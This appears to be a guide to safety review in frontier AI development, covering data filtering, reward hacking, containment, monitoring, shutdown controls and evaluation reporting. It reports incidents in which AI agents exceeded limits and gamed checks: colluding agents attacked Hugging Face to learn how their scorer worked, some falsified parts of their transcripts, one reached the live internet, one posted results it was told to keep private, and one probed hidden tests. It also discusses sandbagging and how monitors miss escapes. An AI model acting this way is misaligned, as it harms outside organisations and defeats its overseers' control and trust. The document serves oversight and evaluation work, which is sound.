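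One way to estimate a filter's recall is to have experts plant hazardous documents in the data. If they plant 500 and the filter catches 480, its estimated recall is 96%, give or take about 1.7 points. At that rate, if the original billion documents included 100,000 hazardous ones, the filter would miss about 4,000. A random sample of 4,000 documents from the filtered data would include none of these 98% of the time, so it would be almost useless for checking the filter.

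The planted documents should be new to the people who built the filter, and should include other languages, slang and technical writing that avoids obvious keywords. The test still covers only hazards the experts thought of. The team should also read documents that the filter almost removed, since these are much more likely to be hazardous than randomly chosen ones.

Reviewers also need to know how much harmless material a filter removes, because a filter that deletes everything has perfect recall. If a filter with 96% recall flags 1% of the harmless documents, it will delete about 10 million of them to catch 96,000 hazardous ones. Many of the 10 million would probably be ordinary biology or medicine. Teams can reduce the loss by running a fast keyword search first, then a more accurate classifier on the documents it flags, though the classifier can't catch hazardous documents that the search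 missed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether filtering training data can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. They filtered the data in stages, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on either filtered or unfiltered data. They then tested what the models knew about topics related to biological threats and tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge through fine-tuning.

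Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of these topics without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. That was more than ten times better than existing protections that developers add after pre-training. This is especially relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

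But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. The coding agent in the earlier example browses the web, so filtering would be less effective for it than for a model with no tools. The models in the study were also small by current standards, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what the filter left in. Questions about related biology are only an indirect measure of the ability to make a weapon.

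Developers can borrow the study's design at data sign-off. The research team already trains small models for the capability forecast, so it could train one on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. If both get the same score on hazardous biology, well above chance, the filter has probably missed something important. If both score close to chance, the models may be too small to show the difference.

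### Leaked test questions

A model that has seen a test during training can get a high score by remembering the answers. OpenAI calls this contamination, and also uses the term for close variants of the questions and for answers the model can look up during the test.

Suppose a model can answer 50% of a 200-question test by its own ability, but 40 of the questions were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. Its score rises to 59%. The higher score makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a hacking test, but it causes a worse error on a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, where it makes the model look safer than it is.

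The team can search the training data for long runs of words from each evaluation question, but this won't find translations or paraphrases. It should also search the reinforcement learning tasks, where somebody may have reused a public test as an exercise. If the team finds a match after training has started, it should tell the evaluation lead which questions to replace.

### Training environments and graders

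Reinforcement learning data doesn't fit easily into a datasheet. The model works on a task in a training environment, such as a folder of faulty code with a command line, and learns to do more of whatever the grader scores highly. The tasks and graders shape the model much as text does in pre-training, so they need approval too.

A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. Training can make a rare cheat common. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at an exercise cheat and always pass, while 20% of its honest attempts pass. A cheating attempt is five times as likely to earn a reward. If each round of attempts simply copied the successful ones from the round before, the odds of cheating would rise fivefold each time:

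odds after k rounds = 5ᵏ × starting odds.

The share of attempts in which the model cheats would rise from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86%. Even if the model cheated in only 1 attempt in 10,000 at first, it would cheat in most attempts after six rounds. Real training changes a model more gradually and also improves its honest attempts, which reduces the advantage of cheating. Still, this compounding is why a small flaw in a grader can do more damage than a few bad web pages.

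Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI security startup, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests don't show how much of the difference comes from faulty graders in training.

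In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI recommends using AI agents, manual review and quality checks to clean training datasets, The Indian Express reported. It also wants developers to adjust graders to penalise models for exploiting the environment. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists analysis of earlier training runs among the recommendations. The guidelines, which also cover containment and monitoring, apply only to reinforcement learning.

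It makes sense to have both agents and people review the environments. Agents can check thousands of environments that people would never have time to read. But an agent may overlook the same loophole as the model in training, especially if the two are closely related, so people should also check a sample of the environments that the agents approved.

For a coding exercise, a reviewer could start by submitting four answers: a blank one, one that edits the tests, one that looks right but is wrong, and a correct one written in an unusual way. Only the last should pass. The reviewer could then run a short trial and read the highest-scoring attempts, because a successful cheat will be among them.

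Reviewers also need to check what the grader can see. In some of OpenAI's training runs, graders accidentally read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A reviewer who checked only whether the graders' scores were correct could easily have missed this. OpenAI relies on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide its intentions. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI became less worried about these incidents after looking into them. OpenAI still expects that enough training of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and it is working on better ways to prevent the mistake. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed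 with the analysis.

Teams often add environments after training has started, so a single signature at data sign-off isn't enough. The reviewer can instead sign a list that gives the digest of each approved environment and grader, as in the evidence manifest. The training software then loads only what is on the list, so a team has to get any new environment reviewed before adding it.

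## Review of training and internal use

The developer can start the main training run once reviewers have approved the data and the training environments. The run soon produces a model that can act on the company's own computers, often with tools. The training and internal-use review covers the period before anyone proposes to release this model, which may last months.

### Why a gate before release comes too late

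A review just before launch can keep a dangerous product from the public, but the model may already have done damage during testing. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this risk to that of a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

Unreleased versions can also be more dangerous than the one the public gets. Researchers often test a model without its usual refusals to find out the worst it can do. A malicious employee, or a thief who got into the company's systems, could use that version for an attack that the released model would refuse to help with.

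Developers also use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer. A model that slightly changed experimental results, or steered researchers towards dead ends, could do harm that a test of the finished product would not show. Researchers would find this hard to notice, since they run experiments because they don't know the answer.

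OpenAI's 2025 framework partly covered training and internal use, because it required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI first treated a model as possibly Critical in August 2026, so the requirement applied to none of its models in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents. Each had to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

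Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

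The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so they could pass impossible tasks. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check.

Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents got into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and obtained secret keys, which exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's 38-page report covers about two months of activity and calls the episode the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

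The outside investigation was narrower: it focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review and had AI do most of the reading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The investigators didn't notice the AI telling any lies, but they weren't confident that they would have caught one.

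A gate at the release decision couldn't have prevented any of this, because nobody was proposing to release anything. The evaluation itself needed approval. A reviewer could have asked whether the isolation between agents had been tested with agents that were trying to communicate, and what the agents would do if a task was impossible.

### The September incident

By September, OpenAI was writing safety cases for training runs. One of them assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved wrong on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the live internet.

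The agent was supposed to do a search task using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to contact a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it sent a test question, got an answer, and then sent 18 more. Fourteen of these contained clues from its task, and four asked how to get wider internet access.

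The second assumption held in this case, but not in all of them. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other agents that had reached outside services, and that the monitoring system had rated the severity of some of these cases too low. Some alerts had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it hadn't got out. An alert rule should depend on whether the agent crossed the boundary, regardless of what it gained.

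OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Some projects may have lost less than 11 days, since OpenAI stopped the other work after the affected run. This pause was separate from the two-week pause in August.

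OpenAI won't resume training the model involved, even though training had already correctly penalised this behaviour. A penalty during training makes an action less likely, but a reviewer can't treat it as proof that the model won't act that way.

### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases on 28 September, during the pause. They turn the decision to continue a reinforcement learning run into a gate, with documents, named reviewers and conditions for stopping.

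The safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what happens after the training team has written it:

1. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
2. The training team responds to the dissent report.
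3. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company has a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on it.

The veto is a big change from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a safety case, and do so independently. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance of stopping it is

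1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 0.875,

or about 88%. With a majority vote, it would be only 50%. The price is more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound runs, vetoes will block 14% of those runs and a majority vote less than 1%. For a run that could cause serious harm, that is probably a price worth paying, because the team can answer the objection and apply again.

The reviewers aren't really independent, because they all read the same document and work for a company that wants the model. The dissent report is therefore important, because it gives them an argument that the training team didn't write. A company that adopts the veto should state in writing whether the chief executive can overrule it.

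According to IT之家, the leaders of a run are responsible for the safety case and for responding to any incident, and the guidelines suggest making both part of their performance reviews. This could backfire if a manager's rating falls whenever someone reports an incident. It would be better to reward fast reporting and a good response, and to penalise managers for incidents they hid or had been warned about.

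Under the guidelines, developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, because it may have generated training data for another model or graded that model's work. Investigators should look for the cause in the training itself, for example by repeating part of it with one element removed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misaligned behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a company would have to decide whether similar runs should wait for the result.

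### Three stages of access

OpenAI's post of 18 November describes three stages, with a safety review before each advance. The stages differ mainly in what the model can access. The last column of the table lists a suggested question for the reviewers at each stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that matter most | Question for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed-off environments without live internet access | Containment and monitoring | Have strong models tried to get out and failed? |
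| Internal deployment | Employees, more of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, limits built into the system, and live monitoring | Does the model respect limits that it could get round? |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment and limits built into the system | Does the evidence still apply to users the company doesn't know? |

OpenAI relies most on containment during training, because that is when it is least certain how the model will behave. When staff start to use the model, the company has to give up some containment, since an assistant that can't read the company's code is of little use to a programmer. The review before internal deployment therefore needs better evidence about the model's behaviour than the review before training did.

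Some of that evidence can come from training. OpenAI counts signs of misalignment during a training run and uses the trend when deciding whether to continue or change the run, according to its *How we measure alignment*. A model that tries to get around restrictions more often in the last week of training than in the first isn't ready for access to Slack, even if its average rate over the whole run is low.

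OpenAI withdrew a model that staff were already using after it got onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite an instruction to keep them private. Transformer reports that the company logged the misbehaviour and improved the safeguards before returning the model to internal use. A gate should work this way when new evidence contradicts an approval. But OpenAI did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident, and no law had required it to withdraw the model.

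The November post says that the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's conclusions about each stage, under the oversight of the board's safety committee. It doesn't specify which cases must go to the group, and a reviewer needs to know this. One simple rule would require the group to review every model in the highest tier and any model about to get a kind of access that no earlier model has had.

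### Testing the isolation

Reviewers of the containment plan need a record of who tried to break the isolation, with which models, for how long, and what they found, because a diagram of firewalls shows only how engineers meant the isolation to work.

OpenAI runs such tests continuously. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. Using teams makes sense after July, when agents did things together that they couldn't have done alone. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also recommend testing every service a model could access during training, such as the stored copy of the web.

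Large evaluations make containment harder to prove. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and a developer runs 20,000 agents. The chance that at least one gets out is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.86.

Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of escape is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, and few red teams make that many serious attempts. Agents also don't act independently, because one that finds a way out can tell the others. A more practical approach is to assume that one layer will fail and test whether the next one holds. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which should be enough to stop the same kind of access.

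### Timing the alerts

In OpenAI's monitoring, small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, AI investigators look at the model's reasoning, its tool use and the sequence of events, and pass serious cases to a person.

The company set two time limits in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring requires the roughly 20% extra computing power mentioned earlier.

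The September incident was a test of these limits under real conditions.

| Step | OpenAI's limit | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes after a concern surfaces | About 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service |
| Decision to pause | 30 minutes, unless staff can show a false alarm | A person began to review the alert after 3 minutes, but the run continued for about 2.5 hours |
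| End of model output | 35 seconds after a stop instruction, under a system announced in November | The automatic stop failed, and staff stopped the run by hand |

The alert was fast, and much faster than in an earlier case at OpenAI. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. Mediafax reports that the company found out on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

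In September, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves, and their indecision delayed the stop by about two hours beyond what the August rule allowed. A developer can find this kind of confusion with a drill. The operations team triggers a realistic alert without warning, preferably at three in the morning, and records when each person acted and whether they knew they had the authority to stop the run.

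OpenAI also ran its new monitoring on a replay of the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed-off environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. Even a response as slow as the one in September would have come more than a day before the breach.

These are the company's own figures, and the replay is a fairly easy test. When OpenAI tested the new system, it already knew what the agents had done. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the monitoring, whereas live agents might try to avoid it. A reviewer should also ask for the number of false alarms, because staff who get 200 alerts a night will probably respond slowly to a real incident.

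Testing monitoring on planted misbehaviour gives broader evidence than a single replay, but small tests are imprecise. In the earlier example, monitoring of the coding agent caught 48 of 50 planted cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The test should include misbehaviour by groups of agents and cases where the agent fails to achieve its goal.

Monitoring also depends on accurate transcripts. The July agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsified parts. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them, but an agent could still falsify a transcript before the system saves it. The operations team should therefore compare transcripts with a separate log from the network or the computer that ran the agent.

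### Demonstrating the shutdown

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output. Every research job gets an identification number. Before the model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If staff or a monitoring system has ended the job, Control Room denies permission.

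*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the output stops within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions for a short time to avoid checking each request from scratch. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. This is the safer default, but a fault in one service could interrupt a lot of research.

OpenAI put the shutdown control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. A shutdown function in each job would depend on every researcher building it correctly. A central control also gives the company far fewer places to test. However, the company has to look for models running outside the system, since Control Room can't stop them.

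CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start when the stop instruction arrives, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem and decide to act. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system or figures on how often it has been used. The rest of the job's code can also keep running without the model. A program the model has already started might continue copying files, so a shutdown test should check what every process is doing after the model's output stops.

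Control Room also enforces the gate by requiring a research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. This is much stronger than a policy of asking researchers to get approval first, because the software can prevent a team from starting without approval. It can't check whether the approval was sound.

### A training safety case for the coding agent

The company with the coding agent could put these kinds of evidence into a short table at the front of its safety case. The table would also list, for each claim, the finding that would end the approval.

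| Claim | Evidence | Approval ends if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach the live internet during training | Attempts by groups of strong models to get out | Any agent makes an outside connection |
| Monitoring catches attempts to get out | Planted cases and replays of past incidents | The system misses a real case or rates it too low |
| Staff can stop the run in time | Timed drills, including at night | A drill or real response exceeds the limit |
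| Training doesn't reward misbehaviour | The review of graders, and counts of misbehaviour during the run | The counts rise for two weeks in a row |

Under the first row, the approval would have ended on 20 September as soon as the alert was confirmed. Staff wouldn't have had to debate whether contacting a chatbot was serious enough to stop a run, because they would have settled that question before training started.

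### Anthropic's approach and outside assessors

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, since rewritten, already contained something close to a training safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. High-risk cases would go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose the board. OpenAI's guidelines leave the decision to senior managers, who know more about the training run but have more to lose from stopping it.

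Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. An outsider needs only two dates to check this. But the wait adds little safety if nobody tests the model during it, so the developer should also say which tests it will finish before the wait ends.

Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

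The assessors could directly test the claims in a training safety case. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models work against their developers: that training didn't encourage this, that hard testing doesn't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's team of six will have four months. A training run may finish sooner, and the findings would then arrive in time only for the next one.

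### Delay and risk

These reviews slow research down. OpenAI says that its stricter security requirements have caused significant costs and delays, and the two pauses together stopped parts of its most important work for up to 25 days in August and September. A developer that pauses may also fall behind less careful competitors that continue.

But a review before a run can also save time. Suppose it delays the start by two days. If it lowers the chance of a later 11-day stoppage by more than 2/11, or about 18 percentage points, the developer saves time on average. The break-even point is probably lower, because the September pause stopped many projects and a review delays only one. Reviewers can also do much of their work while engineers prepare the run.

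This calculation leaves out the harm to others. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents got round their security controls or otherwise affected their systems. ITPro reports that California has sued the company, and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even if the court accepts only some of these claims, people outside the company have already been harmed by tests they knew nothing about.

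It is unclear how much protection the documents provide. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, yet its software already requires an "approved safety case" for every research job that involves an agent. For now, the term must include documents that fall well short of a full safety case. The approvers should therefore list the claims that the evidence doesn't yet support and limit the model's access accordingly. For example, if nobody has tested whether agents can contact one another, the team can run 50 agents instead of 20,000 until somebody has.

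## Evaluation sign-off

At evaluation sign-off, reviewers decide whether the test evidence about the release candidate is complete and sound. Their main document is the evaluation report. Someone who took no part in the tests should be able to judge the results from the report, because the people who ran the tests may have moved on or may want the model to pass.

### What an evaluation report contains

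The report starts by identifying the exact version the team tested, including its system prompt, tools and safeguards. Reviewers can then use the evidence manifest to check whether the results still apply to the build proposed for release.

It also needs to describe the effort that went into each test, including the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a model scores 47% under standard conditions. The score rises to 53% with better supporting software, and to 64% when the model also gets more computing time and the best of five answers is counted. If the pass mark were 60%, the team could decide the result by choosing the conditions.

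A score means little without a baseline. A model that gets 60% on a virology test might be worse than a student or better than a professor. The report should therefore give the scores of people who took the same test, along with their qualifications, how long they had and what they could look up. It should also give the previous model's score, but that isn't enough alone, because if each model is only slightly better than the last, people may not notice when one overtakes the experts.

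The pass mark comes from the frozen evaluation plan, with its date. Next to it, the report should show how uncertain the score is. The coding agent in the earlier example solved 58% of its hacking tasks, and the limit was 60%. If there were 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 percentage points. The agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 65%, so the score doesn't show that the agent is below the limit. With 200 tasks, it would have needed to score 53% or less for the whole range to stay under 60%.

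The report should also include failures, such as tests that crashed and results the team later discarded. Teams often have good reasons to adjust a test while running it, for example because the model misunderstood the instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes Britain, Japan and the United States, recommends in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that teams record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends comparing automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample of answers.

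The report should list what the team didn't test. If the team tested the coding agent only in English and for no more than an hour at a time, the reviewers don't know how well it would handle a week-long project in Portuguese. They can accept the gap, ask for another test, or recommend a limit on how people may use the agent.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum requirement that earns half a point, and most have further requirements for a full point.

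| Group | Minimum that the report must state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability tested and the threat it relates to; whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability; one sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions and the form of the answers; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and whether anyone checked the grading |
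| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | Which version the team tested and whether it matches the released one; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools and sampling methods |
| Performance | The average or best score, with its uncertainty; results under other conditions, or a statement that there are none |
| Baseline | How many people took the test, their qualifications, scores, time and resources; or a reason for having no human baseline, and another comparison |
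| Interpretation | The conclusion and its effect on the company's decisions; what evidence would have changed it; likely improvement over the next 3–6 months; how long staff had to consider the results; any notable disagreement |

Asking how long staff had to consider the results is unusual, but the answer is very useful to a reviewer, because a safety team that receives its results the day before launch can do little more than read them.

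The minimum and full credit differ most clearly on the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. A developer only has to describe that evidence to meet the minimum, but for full credit it must also state whether it registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available. STREAM has 23 criteria if alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, are counted once. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific results that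 would have overturned its conclusions.

Individual tests scored lower than the combined figure suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test, but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's highest-scoring test met 11 of 23 at least partly, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

Two of the gaps could change a reader's conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. In one of these comparisons, the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

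OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a virology test with one correct answer per question. The test's designers later published their recommended method, in which the model must select every correct answer. Under that method, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in the tested ability that the easier version had not shown.

These three reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed. But incomplete reporting is still common for AI benchmarks in general. In *Evaluation Cards: A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a public collection of benchmark results, 78% of the results leave out at least one detail of the setup, most often the limit on output length.

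A high STREAM score doesn't mean that the tests were good, because a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the paper behind the collection, warns that developers may present a complete report as proof of a rigorous evaluation, which it calls "safetywashing". Reviewers can use STREAM to check whether they have enough information, but they still have to judge the test themselves.

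### Testing a version without refusals

Systems in the highest tier also need a dangerous-capability report, which compares the model's capabilities with each capability threshold. The team should also test a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the model declined to answer. If a model can solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses 40% of them, it scores about 42%, even though an attacker who gets past the refusals could use it to solve 70%.

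Removing the refusals can also damage a model's other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. The safest approach is to test both versions and use the higher score. Evidence that the safeguards work belongs in the documents for the release decision.

OpenAI's Capabilities Report, formerly called the Preparedness Scorecard, serves the same purpose. OpenAI relies on automated tests to keep up with frequent improvements to its models, and has experts do "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things.

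The 2025 framework treats sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) as a research area that still needs better tests. Sandbagging could lower every score in a Capabilities Report, so reviewers should ask how the team checked for it. One method is to train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then jumps, the first score was probably too low, whether because the model was sandbagging or because the testers used poor prompts.

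### What outside testers can see

An outside test is worth more when the testers have good access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the report on its results came out in June 2026, and METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final version of the model
- a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software
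- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published account. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An outside report should always disclose such conditions, because readers can't tell from the text whether a company removed something.

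METR also relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores when it concluded that Sol was below the Critical level for AI research. A reviewer who treated METR's and OpenAI's conclusions as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

Government institutes can see material that developers don't want to publish. According to Reed and colleagues, several developers already share many details of their evaluations with national AI safety institutes. STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of a public report if an independent party, such as an institute, sees them and makes a statement about them. For example, an institute could confirm, without revealing the testers' methods, that they made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities.

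People who only read about a test know less about its conditions than those who ran it. "Tested by a government institute" could mean a month with a model without guardrails or two days with the public version. The report should therefore describe an institute's access in the same detail as METR's, including the version, the tools, the dates and whether the institute could see the model's reasoning.

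### Failures too rare to see in a test

Suppose a team runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 300 trials the bound is about 1%. The same formula shows that a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires the roughly 30,000 escape attempts mentioned earlier. The last column of the table shows what each bound would allow if people used the system a million times a day.

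| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The real number of failures may be far lower, but the test can't show this. Whether 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on what they are. A company might accept 100 clumsy translations, but not 100 leaked medical records.

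One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The team would then need about 470 trials in total, with no more than one failure, to bring it back to 1%.

The trials must also be independent. If a team runs each of 30 prompts ten times, it has 300 results, but the model may respond to a given prompt in much the same way each time. In the worst case, the 300 results are equivalent to 30 trials, which give a bound of about 10%.

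The bound also applies only to the kind of situation tested. Developers often choose difficult prompts on purpose, and OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. Using results from ordinary conversations to predict behavior under attack is a worse mistake, because a low failure rate there is weak evidence of what happens when an attacker spends a week looking for one prompt that works.

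The furniture shop's chatbot revealed no other customer's order in 500 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the leak rate. At 1,000 conversations a day, that would allow six leaks a day. But the shop has better evidence, because an engineer limited the chatbot's account to the orders of the customer in the conversation. When a failure has to be extremely rare, it is usually easier to make it impossible by design than to run enough tests.

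### Three scores for one model

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a score can depend on one grading decision. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

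Sol cheated in more of its attempts than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
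|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

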